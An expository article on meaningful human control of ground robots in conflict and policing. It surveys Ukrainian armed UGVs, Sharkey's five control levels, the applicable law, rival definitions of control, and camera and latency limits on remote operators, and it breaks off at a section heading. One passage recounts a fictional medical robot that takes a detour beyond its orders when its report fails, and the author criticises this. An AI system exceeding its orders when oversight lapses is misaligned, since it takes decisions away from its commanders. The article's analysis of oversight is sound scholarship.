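# Meaningful Human Control of Ground Robots in Low-Intensity Conflict and Policing

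## Ground robots, low-intensity conflict and the law that applies

A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a wheeled, tracked or legged machine that moves over land with no operator aboard. It is driven remotely by a person, by its own software, or by both together. Armies use ground robots to carry supplies, bring back the wounded, clear mines and sometimes fire weapons. Police forces use them mostly to deal with suspected bombs and inspect places where an officer could get hurt.

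Much of this work happens among civilians, and it has led governments, lawyers and engineers to debate *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people, not only machines, decide on the use of force, with enough knowledge, time and authority for the decision to count. The debate concerns both whether a human decides at all and whether that human is in a position to decide well, and the two questions are easy to confuse. A soldier who fires a robot's gun over a poor video link has clearly decided to fire, but may not have seen enough to decide well.

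### The parts of the machine

A ground robot has five parts, whatever its job. The platform is the vehicle itself, with its hull, motor, power supply, and wheels, tracks or legs. Sensors, usually daylight and thermal cameras and sometimes a laser scanner, detect the surroundings. A radio, satellite or cable link carries pictures to the operator and commands to the robot. The operator station may be no more than a screen and a hand controller. The payload is what the robot is there to carry or use, such as a gripper arm, a stretcher or a machine gun.

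These parts are easy to recombine. *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units are testing a two-rifle turret that also fits other wheeled and tracked robots. A supply robot can therefore become an armed one without a new vehicle design.

The word "autonomous" is ambiguous because a robot can be autonomous in one function and not in another. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), for example, describes autonomy in movement, not in the use of a weapon. The robot covered nearly 20 km along a preset route without operator intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it, and cameras and sensors helped the robot navigate and detect obstacles. The regiment claims the mission was a world first.

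The *critical functions* are selecting a target and engaging it, which means applying force to it; some states add identifying it. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. By that definition, a fixed gun that selects and shoots its own targets is an autonomous weapon, but a robot that drives itself for 20 km and fires only when a soldier presses the trigger is not. Plenty of software falls between these two cases. Ukraine's Gnom robots, for example, have a ballistic calculator that adjusts for distance, which helps the operator hit a target but does not choose the target (Business Standard, *Power arcade*, 2026).

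### What armies and police now field

Most of the current evidence comes from Ukraine. News Anyway's *Ukraine's Robot Army Deploys the M2 Browning to Shield Front-Line Troops* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the country's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than double the total for 2025. Much of the robots' work is haulage, and UA.News reports 31,398 logistics and evacuation missions for October 2026 alone. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, adds surveillance, mine laying and use as remote-controlled bombs. He also describes an early assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which some of the ground robots were assigned to fire machine guns.

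A person still seems to do most of the firing on the armed robots. The Droid TW, a small armoured Ukrainian robot, usually carries the M2 Browning, a heavy machine gun. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that one of them worked front-line positions for 45 days. Its pilot can sit as far as 15 miles away, and the artificial intelligence that LBC describes is for crossing rough terrain. Two other Ukrainian firms make equipment for the same gun. FRDM Group makes a remotely controlled robot, and Frontline Robotics makes what News Anyway calls an autonomous module, which could mean anything from tracking a moving target to choosing one. These accounts rely heavily on manufacturers, military units and ministries, which all have something to promote, so they are better evidence of what the robots carry than of whether a person or software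 fires the weapon.

Outside Ukraine, armed ground robots have spread slowly. Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* notes that armed drones were adopted rapidly by comparison, and that armed ground robots have lacked successful procurement programmes. Unarmed machines are more common. Japan's army used the Vision 60, a remotely operated robot dog, in a drill in January 2026. According to Business Standard, it is used for remote inspection, perimeter surveillance and mapping. Police robots are also mostly unarmed and remotely operated.

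### Five levels of human control

A person and a machine can divide the work in several ways without either doing everything. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts these into five levels. Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wrote the paper for the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. He adapted the scale from older research on how people supervise machinery. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) discusses it at greater length.

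| Level | Who does what in an attack | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
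| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects Level 3, even though nothing happens at that level until a human approves it, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on a control interface for Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. He has the same worry about Level 2, where a tired or hurried operator may simply take the top entry on a ranked list.

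Level 4 adds time pressure and reverses the default, so the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. Sharkey cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. The Tomahawk experiment and the Patriot losses are good reasons to distrust Levels 3 and 4. But neither involved a ground robot, and directing missiles is a different job from watching a street, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a ground robot's operator would make mistakes.

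Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the five levels with slight changes and proposed if-then rules for applying them. Under these rules, the law would require a level of control that depends on the weapon's mission, where it performs that mission and how, so the right level could differ from one use to the next.

Sharkey does not discuss ground robots, but three familiar kinds are fairly easy to assign to a level. The operator of a *bomb-disposal robot* steers it up to a suspicious bag, studies the bag through the cameras, and may then fire a jet of water to break up the device. This is Level 1, though it may not count as an attack.

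A *remotely fired gun* such as the Droid TW also belongs at Level 1 by the wording of the table, provided no software proposes the targets. But Sharkey also requires the operator to be fully aware of the target area at the moment of attack, to have time to weigh the need for the attack and the likely harm to others, to be able to react when something changes, and to have a quick way to break off. An operator miles away, with a narrow view and an enemy closing in, may meet few of these conditions. If the maker adds software that marks likely targets on the screen, the gun moves towards Level 2 or Level 3, even though a human still fires it.

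A *sentry gun* that detects people on a border or perimeter and fires by itself is at Level 5, or at Level 4 if a guard has a few seconds to stop it. The same gun may be at Level 1 when switched to manual, because the levels describe how a weapon is used more than its hardware.

### Low-intensity conflict is a soldier's term

How much human control a ground robot needs depends partly on where it works, and many of the hardest settings are low-intensity conflicts. The US Army and Air Force field manual *Military Operations in Low Intensity Conflict* (1990) defines these as political and military confrontations between states or groups, below conventional war and above routine peaceful competition. They tend to be long and range from subversion to armed force. The manual covers insurgency and counterinsurgency, the fight against terrorism, peacekeeping, and a mixed category of "peacetime contingency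 operations". Its examples of urban guerrilla warfare include Northern Ireland and the civil war in Lebanon.

Lawyers do not use the term "low-intensity conflict", because it has no legal consequences. The category of peacetime contingency operations includes disaster relief and air strikes, and hardly any rule on the use of force could sensibly cover both. The manual's legal appendix refers planners to international law, American law and the law of the host country, and contains no separate law of low-intensity conflict. Even the manual's introduction describes the name as a misnomer, since the people closest to the violence face an immediate threat.

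### When violence becomes armed conflict

The applicable law depends on whether an *armed conflict* exists. If one does, international humanitarian law governs the fighting and permits attacks on fighters and military objects, within limits. Any resort to armed force between two states generally qualifies. Violence between a government and an armed group, or between armed groups, must meet a higher threshold to count as a *non-international armed conflict*.

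The test comes from a 1995 decision by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Duško Tadić. IRMCT's *Armed conflict*, a case-law digest from the tribunal's successor, quotes the test as "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. Later courts read this as requiring both an organised group and intense violence.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classifies conflicts for its own work, and the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) lists what to look for. Signs of *organisation* include:

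- a command structure with disciplinary rules, and a headquarters
- control of territory
- access to weapons, recruits and training
- the ability to plan operations, and to negotiate a ceasefire with one voice

Signs of *intensity* include the number and length of the clashes, the weapons and ammunition used, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who flee. No single sign is decisive, and no minimum duration is required, though the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that one use of force would be enough. Motive is irrelevant, so a drug cartel with a chain of command and enough firepower could qualify, as a liberation movement could.

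Riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence" fall below the threshold of armed conflict under Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty quoted in Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Non-international armed conflict*. A city can have shootings every night and stay below the threshold if the gangs are loosely organized and the clashes are small. In such a city, the law of armed conflict gives nobody permission to attack, and human rights law and national law govern the use of force.

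No central authority decides whether a situation is an armed conflict. The ICRC notes that the parties must decide this themselves, and that some deny a conflict exists because they regard the other side as illegitimate. A government that sends an armed robot into a district may therefore also judge, at least at first, which rules the robot's operator must follow.

### One patrol, one armed man

Suppose soldiers are patrolling a shopping street with a robot that carries a remotely fired machine gun. Sixty metres ahead, a man with a rifle slung over his shoulder steps out of a doorway. He has not noticed the patrol, and the operator has the gun aimed at him.

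Under humanitarian law, whether the operator may shoot him depends first on who he is. If he is a fighter in an armed group that is party to the conflict, the operator may shoot him at once and without warning, although he threatens nobody at that moment. But the patrol must do what it feasibly can to check that he is a fighter, the expected harm to shoppers must not be excessive relative to the military gain, and nobody may shoot him if he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers disagree on whether the patrol must also try to capture him when it safely could. If he is a shopkeeper guarding his stock, he is a civilian, and shooting him is unlawful.

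Under human rights law, which governs policing, whether soldiers may shoot a man carrying a rifle depends on what he is doing. The law permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and the ICRC describes its rules on force as more restrictive than those for combat. If the man's rifle is slung and he threatens nobody, the soldiers should challenge him, disarm him and perhaps arrest him. They may not kill him just because they know he belongs to an armed group. They may shoot if he aims the rifle at someone and nothing less will stop him.

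So the same shot can be lawful under humanitarian law and unlawful under human rights law, even though the operator sees the same image on the screen in both cases.

Policing rules are generally stricter than the rules for combat, but *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016) discusses two exceptions: *riot control agents*, such as tear gas, and *expanding bullets*, which flatten inside the body. Police use both, but the law explicitly prohibits them in combat. A robot that fires tear gas might therefore be lawful at a riot but unlawful in a firefight nearby.

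### Two bodies of law in one city

Humanitarian law and human rights law can both apply in the same city on the same day. In an internal conflict, according to the Tadić passage in the IRMCT digest, humanitarian law covers all the territory under a party's control, whether or not combat takes place there. The ICRC holds that human rights law applies in both peace and armed conflict. The two therefore overlap, and which rules govern a shot depends on what is happening where it is fired.

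The overlap between policing and combat is clearest in an occupation, because an occupying army has to keep public order as well as fight. A patrol guarding a market in the morning is doing police work, so the soldiers may not shoot a thief for running from a stall. If an armed group opens fire on the same patrol from a rooftop that afternoon, the rules of combat apply.

The ICRC's *Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (2014) notes that armies in internal conflicts and occupations increasingly do both combat and law enforcement, and that the line between the two is sometimes hard to draw. In 2012 the ICRC brought experts together to work through specific scenarios, and Gaggioli edited the report of the meeting, *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (2013). According to Just Security, the experts concentrated on situations in internal conflicts where it is unclear which set of rules governs lethal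 force.

When the situation changes from market to rooftop, the operator of a remotely fired gun gets different orders. With a gun at Level 4 or Level 5, somebody would have to notice the change and reset the gun before it selected its next target.

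## What "meaningful human control" means

Hardly anyone argues for weapons under no human control, but people disagree about how much control is needed, over which decision, and at what moment. Since 2013, campaigners, researchers and governments have defined *meaningful human control* in several ways, and the same machine can meet some of these definitions but not others.

An imaginary checkpoint illustrates the differences. During an armed conflict in a city, soldiers have parked a tracked robot with a machine gun beside a road. In the *remote setting* (Level 1 on Sharkey's scale), an operator in a nearby building watches the camera feed and fires the gun with a trigger. In the *veto setting* (Level 4), software detects anyone who crosses a painted line, alerts the operator and fires after five seconds unless the operator objects. A few of the people who cross the line may be attackers,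 but most will be civilians, such as a driver who missed the sign or a child running after a ball.

### Control over individual attacks

The phrase entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that works on the law of weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini trace the words back to T. K. Adams's 2001 article on future warfare.

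Article 36 was responding to the British government's promise to parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

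"Human control" on its own therefore rules out very little. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, if only where it goes and what it looks for, and Article 36 considered that plainly insufficient. The group demanded control over *individual attacks*, with at least three requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners know the target area, the purpose of the mission, why the system proposes a particular target, and what the weapon will do there, at once and in the longer term.
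- *Action.* A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The veto setting fails on action because the gun fires when the operator does nothing, which is not a positive act. The remote setting passes on action but may fail on information. In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) argued that someone who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in any substantive sense. An operator is in much the same position if glare on the lens keeps them from seeing whether a man is raising his hands.

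The meaning of "attack" matters because humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan or decide on one. They must verify the target, weigh the harm to civilians and call the attack off if circumstances change. Article 36 argues that only people can owe these duties. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the law, and a commander must foresee the results of that process when judging whether the attack is legal.

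One attack can include several shots at several objects, but it needs some limit in space, time and purpose. Otherwise a commander could approve a whole operation at once without anyone judging the separate killings within it. The officer at the checkpoint might call an eight-hour shift one attack and say that he judged it when he switched the gun on. On Article 36's reading, this definition of an attack is too broad because each person who crosses the line needs a fresh judgement.

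The 2016 paper also reworked the requirements into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability, which now extends to the people who make and maintain the weapon. Predictability depends on the place as well as the machine, and a busy street changes by the minute even if the area covered is as small as a painted line. In equally complex places, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control, because people come and go and the commander's purpose may change.

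Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) likewise applies the phrase to a weapon's critical functions, so a robot that drives itself to a checkpoint is not a problem as long as people control its gun.

### An informed decision

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American researchers, took a more descriptive approach. They studied how people use existing weapons, some of them partly autonomous, and asked what control consists of in practice. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found three essential components:

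- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have the training to exercise it.

According to an article in *Just Security*, a definition of meaningful human control should address advocates' fears that autonomous weapons will leave nobody accountable, let people off-load moral responsibility for killing, or run out of control on the battlefield.

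The components do not require a positive act for every attack. An informed, conscious decision "about the use of weapons" could be the decision to switch the gun on. If engineers have tested the checkpoint robot and the officer understands it, the veto setting may therefore satisfy two of the three components. The difficulty is lawfulness, because the officer who activates the gun cannot know who will cross the line during the next hour. He might know enough on a fenced strip that no civilian can enter. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, then, the veto setting fails because the robot is used on a street open to civilians, whereas Article 36 rejects the setting because the officer has only a veto. The remote setting passes if the operator has the training and a good enough picture of the scene.

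The two researchers were also less committed to the idea than its advocates. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), told states that these points explain how people control weapons today, but it took no position on whether the concept is useful or necessary, or whether states should adopt it (CNAS, 2015).

### Tracking and tracing

The most abstract account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises that theory as holding people responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons for and against acting. A man who flinches during a seizure fails this test, while a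 man who throws a punch in anger usually passes it, since he would have stopped if a child had stepped in the way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of machines. *Tracking* means that the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, it holds fire when there is a reason to do so. *Tracing* means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who helped design or use it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour.

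Neither condition mentions a trigger. In principle a machine could satisfy both with nobody watching, and a gun in human hands could fail both.

The veto setting almost certainly fails tracking. The software responds to someone crossing a line, which is not a reason to kill them. Only the operator can take account of the fact that the person is carrying a bomb towards a crowd, which may be a reason to fire, or is seven years old, which is a reason not to. The operator must recognise such facts within five seconds, every time. Tracing is easier to satisfy, because the officer who had the line painted and chose the setting may know exactly what the gun will do, so there is somebody to blame for a death. An army can therefore know who is responsible for a weapon even when nobody properly controls it, though people often treat responsibility and control as the same thing.

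The remote setting normally meets both conditions. But a poor picture weakens tracking, and tracing is weaker if the operator does not know that the picture arrives a second late.

The account is hard to use as a test, though. No system responds to every moral reason, and the two philosophers give no threshold that an engineer could design to. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory people can act on, and that description fits tracking well.

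### A level that varies with the use

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a single rule for every weapon will be too loose for some and too strict for others. Their example of a loose rule is the "wider loop", which the Dutch government has advocated. Under it, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, and the weapon may then act alone. That can work when commanders already know the target's position, but it gives them little control over attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly. Where civilians are present, the state still has a duty of care but cannot influence what happens after launch. A rule against all autonomy would be too strict, since it would also prohibit defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and draws few objections.

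The two authors derive three jobs for the human from the main objections to autonomous weapons. A person must act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, be someone a court can hold to account, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision about life, injury or property. Their if-then rules set the level of control these jobs require in each use.

People should normally choose the targets, at Level 1 or Level 2. Less human control than this needs an exception that states have agreed on. Approving the machine's choice (Level 3) might be enough for a target that planners selected in advance, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. A veto (Level 4) might be enough for certain defensive weapons. A weapon that can learn, work in swarms or linger in search of targets is less predictable, which is a reason for more human control.

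The veto setting fails at the checkpoint on three points: the targets are people, nobody has selected them in advance, and civilians are everywhere. A gun on the same robot could still qualify for Level 4 if it were used to shoot down incoming mortar rounds.

In their 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini made an exception allowing a veto for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". An army could claim that guarding a checkpoint is such a function, although their examples were all systems that defend against shells and rockets, and they asked for at least Level 3 when the targets are human. Their later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, ruled out that claim by limiting the exception to defence against objects.

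The remote setting meets the default, but the paper adds conditions on its quality. Operators need training in what the system gets wrong and a display they can understand. If software proposes targets, it should also show why.

Militaries have sometimes reached similar conclusions on their own. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area the operator had designated. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. Afghanistan was a counterinsurgency among civilians, so this case resembles a city checkpoint more than most examples from missile warfare do.

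Their scheme is better than a single formula at explaining why the same veto can be acceptable for one weapon but not another. Its weakness is political, because states would have to negotiate the exceptions one by one, and the countries that build these weapons have shown little interest in binding rules.

### Controls on the gun, the street and the operator

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the practical measures for human control into three kinds. Users can restrict *the weapon*, for example by limiting its types of target, its area and hours of operation, or by making it switch itself off. They can restrict *the environment*, with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians away. Or they can shape *the interaction of human and machine* so that an operator can supervise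 the weapon and step in.

These measures can partly make up for one another. The soldiers might run the veto setting only during a night curfew, fence off the line, put up lit signs, and give the operator a second camera and thirty seconds instead of five. Each change reduces the chance that the gun shoots a lost driver. But a checkpoint exists for people to pass through, so the army cannot clear the street of civilians without defeating its purpose. The weapon and the operator must then do more to prevent mistaken shootings, and an operator with five seconds can do little. The remote setting also relies heavily on the operator, but there the operator decides whether to fire.

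A commander can use the three kinds as a checklist, but they set no threshold for when he has done enough. They therefore work better alongside one of the other accounts than as a replacement for it.

### American "appropriate judgment" and its British cousin

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control." Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, instead requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The standard dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 edition.

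"Judgment" is easier to satisfy than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to deploy a weapon and then have no means of stopping it. "Appropriate" makes the standard looser still. American diplomats argued in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini would agree, but they want states to settle the exceptions jointly, whereas the directive leaves them to the Pentagon.

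The veto setting raises difficulties under the directive, but the remote setting does not. The 2012 edition let supervised weapons defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not select humans as targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that senior officials could override this limit. The 2023 edition likewise exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review only when they target *materiel*, meaning equipment and munitions, and it requires that review for most other autonomous weapons. The gun at the checkpoint would therefore need approval from senior officials, which the directive does not forbid them to give.

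Britain has moved towards similar language. A policy published with its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy treats weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the recognition of a limit but complained that the policy lacked detail. The checkpoint example illustrates the problem, since one officer could call a five-second veto appropriate in the context of frequent car bombs, while another could call it inappropriate in the context of a shopping street. The UN negotiators have adopted a related formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

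### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "control" with *meaningful human command*. They build on *mission command*, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would take the place of the subordinate. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who used it differently, to propose instructions that a commander records in advance, modelled on the directives that patients leave about their medical care.

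Their case against control is partly practical. A system that needs a constant radio link stops working properly when the enemy jams the link. Waiting for a human also loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so a scheme based on individual operators suits them badly.

To show how command would work, they use a fictional story about an unarmed ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The robot offers three routes, and the commander chooses one with partial cover. He orders the robot to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot tries to report this, but the message fails to get through, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when he later learns of it.

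Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting for permission could have killed the patient. The same freedom would be alarming in a weapon, which could exceed its orders whenever the link failed, when nobody could stop it. The story is an invented illustration, so it gives no evidence about how real robots would behave.

They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the machine's actions and can intervene. That definition makes their argument easier. Horowitz and Scharre ask for an informed decision, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a system that responds to reasons. Neither pair insists on constant supervision. The point about jamming counts against remote operation and vetoes, but much less against these two accounts.

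The human command view does not clearly settle the checkpoint case. The commander intends to protect soldiers from attack, and "shoot whoever crosses" expresses that intention poorly. To carry it out faithfully, a robot would have to tell an attacker from a lost driver, and it could act alone only within limits that the army had tested and certified. An army that trusted its testing could approve the veto setting, and perhaps remove the veto. The remote setting would be acceptable but fragile, because it depends on the link. The ICRC rejected a related argument in 2019 when, as Amoroso and Tamburrini report, it told states that using autonomy to carry out a commander's intention does not adequately capture the control that humanitarian law requires.

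### Why the verdicts differ

| Account | Remote setting | Veto setting |
|---|---|---|
| Control over individual attacks | Passes if the operator knows enough | Fails anywhere |
| Informed decision | Passes with training and a good picture | Fails on this street |
| Tracking and tracing | Usually passes | Fails tracking, may pass tracing |
| Level that varies with the use | Passes | Fails for human targets |
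| SIPRI and ICRC measures | Depends on the mix of measures | Depends on the mix, which is weak here |
| Dutch "wider loop" | Passes | Could pass on the commander's planning |
| US "appropriate judgment" | Passes | Possible with senior approval |
| Meaningful human command | Passes, but the link is fragile | Possible after testing and certification |

Nearly all the disagreement is about the veto setting, and most of it comes from different views about when the decision to use force is made. If the officer makes it when he switches the gun on, then a person has decided, and the remaining question is whether he planned well. But if someone has to decide separately about each person who crosses, then no one has made that decision when the operator doesn't use the veto.

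Small changes to the case show other differences between the accounts. Suppose the operator has a minute to respond instead of five seconds. The extra time makes no difference on Article 36's account, because the gun still fires if the operator does nothing. It helps a good deal with tracking, because the operator will now recognise most children and most drivers who have made a mistake.

If the gun instead waits for the operator to press "yes", a person starts the attack by a positive act, and Article 36 would question whether that person knew enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject this arrangement, because approving a machine's choice is only Level 3 control, which they accept for unplanned human targets only where there are no civilians.

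Moving the gun to the fenced strip changes Horowitz and Scharre's answer but not Article 36's. This variation has limited relevance to low-intensity conflict. Armies and police mostly put ground robots in towns because people live there, so a permission that depends on the absence of civilians will seldom apply.

### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Critics object that "meaningful" has no definite meaning for a soldier, an engineer or a judge. The United States has called the concept subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu, who add that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of humanitarian law. Its vagueness did help diplomacy by giving governments with very different aims something to discuss, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count this "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for the concept's success. But if a treaty were equally ambiguous, all parties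 could sign it without changing what they do.

Article 36 has replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are no better, because states would still have to spell out what kind of control they mean. The group prefers "meaningful" because it is general and suggests something human rather than bureaucratic. Its argument is a fair answer to the American government, which prefers "appropriate", but it does not show that a court could apply either word.

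A better defence is that law often relies on open standards. Negligence law requires drivers to take "reasonable" care, and no statute lists in advance everything that a reasonable driver does. Humanitarian law's limit on "excessive" harm to civilians is just as open. In 2013 Article 36 observed that nobody can explain where the tipping point between harm and military gain lies. The rule works because people have to make a moral judgement, and others then argue over whether it was right. A state that accepts "excessive" can hardly reject "meaningful" just because it is open to interpretation.

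The comparison with "reasonable" has limits, however. Courts have worked out what that word means through many decisions about particular drivers, doctors and landlords, but international courts seldom rule on individual attacks, and much of the evidence stays secret. Britain, for instance, publishes neither its reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement, as Article 36 noted. The standard's meaning would probably become clear faster in policing, where a shooting can lead to an inquest, a prosecution or a human rights case.

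The accounts of meaningful control disagree even about what to measure, whereas lawyers arguing about reasonable care disagree only about how much of it is enough. One lawyer might look for a positive act, another for a well-planned deployment and a third for a machine that responds to reasons, and decided cases would not reconcile them. Criminal law adds a further problem, since people must be able to know in advance what it prohibits. An operator who did nothing during a five-second alarm could fairly complain that he could not have known from the word "meaningful" that he was breaking the law.

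Several writers have tried to specify what the phrase requires. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook recommends judging any proposed weapon by three factors he calls time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels and Article 36's elements serve the same purpose. The objection is therefore right about the phrase alone, but it is much weaker against a rule that specifies which decision a person must make, about what, and with what information.

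If a treaty required a person to see each human target and choose to fire, the veto setting would plainly be illegal. A judge would still have to decide whether the remote operator, with that camera and that much time, had seen enough. Courts already answer similar questions of degree about reasonable care.

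## What a remote operator can see, judge and stop in time

Most accounts of meaningful human control accept a remotely fired gun if the operator knows enough and has time to use that knowledge. Whether a real operator meets this condition depends on several steps. A camera captures part of a street, and a link carries the picture to a screen. The operator must notice what matters in it, judge what to do, and send a command back over the link to a motor or a trigger. Weakness at any step can leave the operator formally in charge but with little influence over what happens.

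### What the camera leaves out

A soldier sees roughly half the circle around him without turning his head, and he can hear what happens behind him. A robot's camera usually covers much less. With a 40-degree lens, the picture is about 11 metres wide at a distance of 15 metres, but less than 4 metres wide at 5 metres. Someone who walks past at that closer distance, at 1.5 metres a second, is on the screen for about 2.4 seconds. The operator may never see where that person came from or who was with them. Researchers who study remote operation call this the *keyhole effect*.

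A wider lens shows more of the street in less detail. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and a man is 60 metres away, the distance used in the earlier patrol example. Each pixel covers about 2.3 centimetres at that distance with the 40-degree lens and just over 6 centimetres with a 90-degree lens. A mobile phone in the man's hand would be three pixels across with the narrower lens and one with the wider lens. Dust, darkness and video compression remove more detail. These figures measure the detail lost by using a wider lens, but they can't be used to predict how many mistakes the operator will make.

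Extra cameras improve coverage, but the operator still has to choose which picture to watch. MAARS, an armed robot that QinetiQ developed for the American military, has seven cameras for driving, looking around and aiming. One objection to MAARS was that its machine-gun bullets could travel beyond the range of its sensors. An operator might correctly identify a gunman 60 metres away without knowing that there are people 600 metres behind him.

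### What delay does to driving and firing

Because of delay on the link, the operator sees the scene as it was a moment earlier, and the robot receives each command a moment after it is sent. If the delay is half a second each way, a person crossing the street at 1.5 metres a second moves 75 centimetres before the picture reaches the operator and another 75 before the command reaches the robot.

A remote operator also can't stop a gun immediately. A medium machine gun fires roughly ten rounds a second. If a child runs into the line of fire, the gun will fire about ten more rounds in the second or so before a cease-fire order takes effect, even if the operator reacts instantly.

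Experiments on driving suggest that much shorter delays matter. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten volunteers, with an average age of 23, to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick as quickly and accurately as they could. The delay between joystick and robot ranged from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As it grew, the volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so an operator may be struggling before the driving looks any worse.

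Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, because speed and brain activity showed no significant change between 400 and 500. That seems a weak basis for a safety limit, since an experiment with ten people can easily miss a real change. For one of the three brain measures, the margin of error is wide enough to include another change as large as the one between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Accuracy had also declined well before the delay reached 400 milliseconds.

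Software that drives from a delayed picture can fail more abruptly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which an automatic controller, rather than a human, tried to keep a vehicle in its lane. The controller worked with short delays, but the share of completed drives fell sharply as the one-way picture delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. Delaying the commands made performance worse.

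People's performance may decline more gradually because they slow down, as the volunteers did. An operator can slow the robot but not the people around it, so slowing down helps more with driving than with a decision about force. Neither experiment included a weapon, and both kept the delay constant within each condition. The delay on a real radio link varies, which probably makes it harder for an operator to learn how far ahead to aim.

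### Ten seconds as a person approaches

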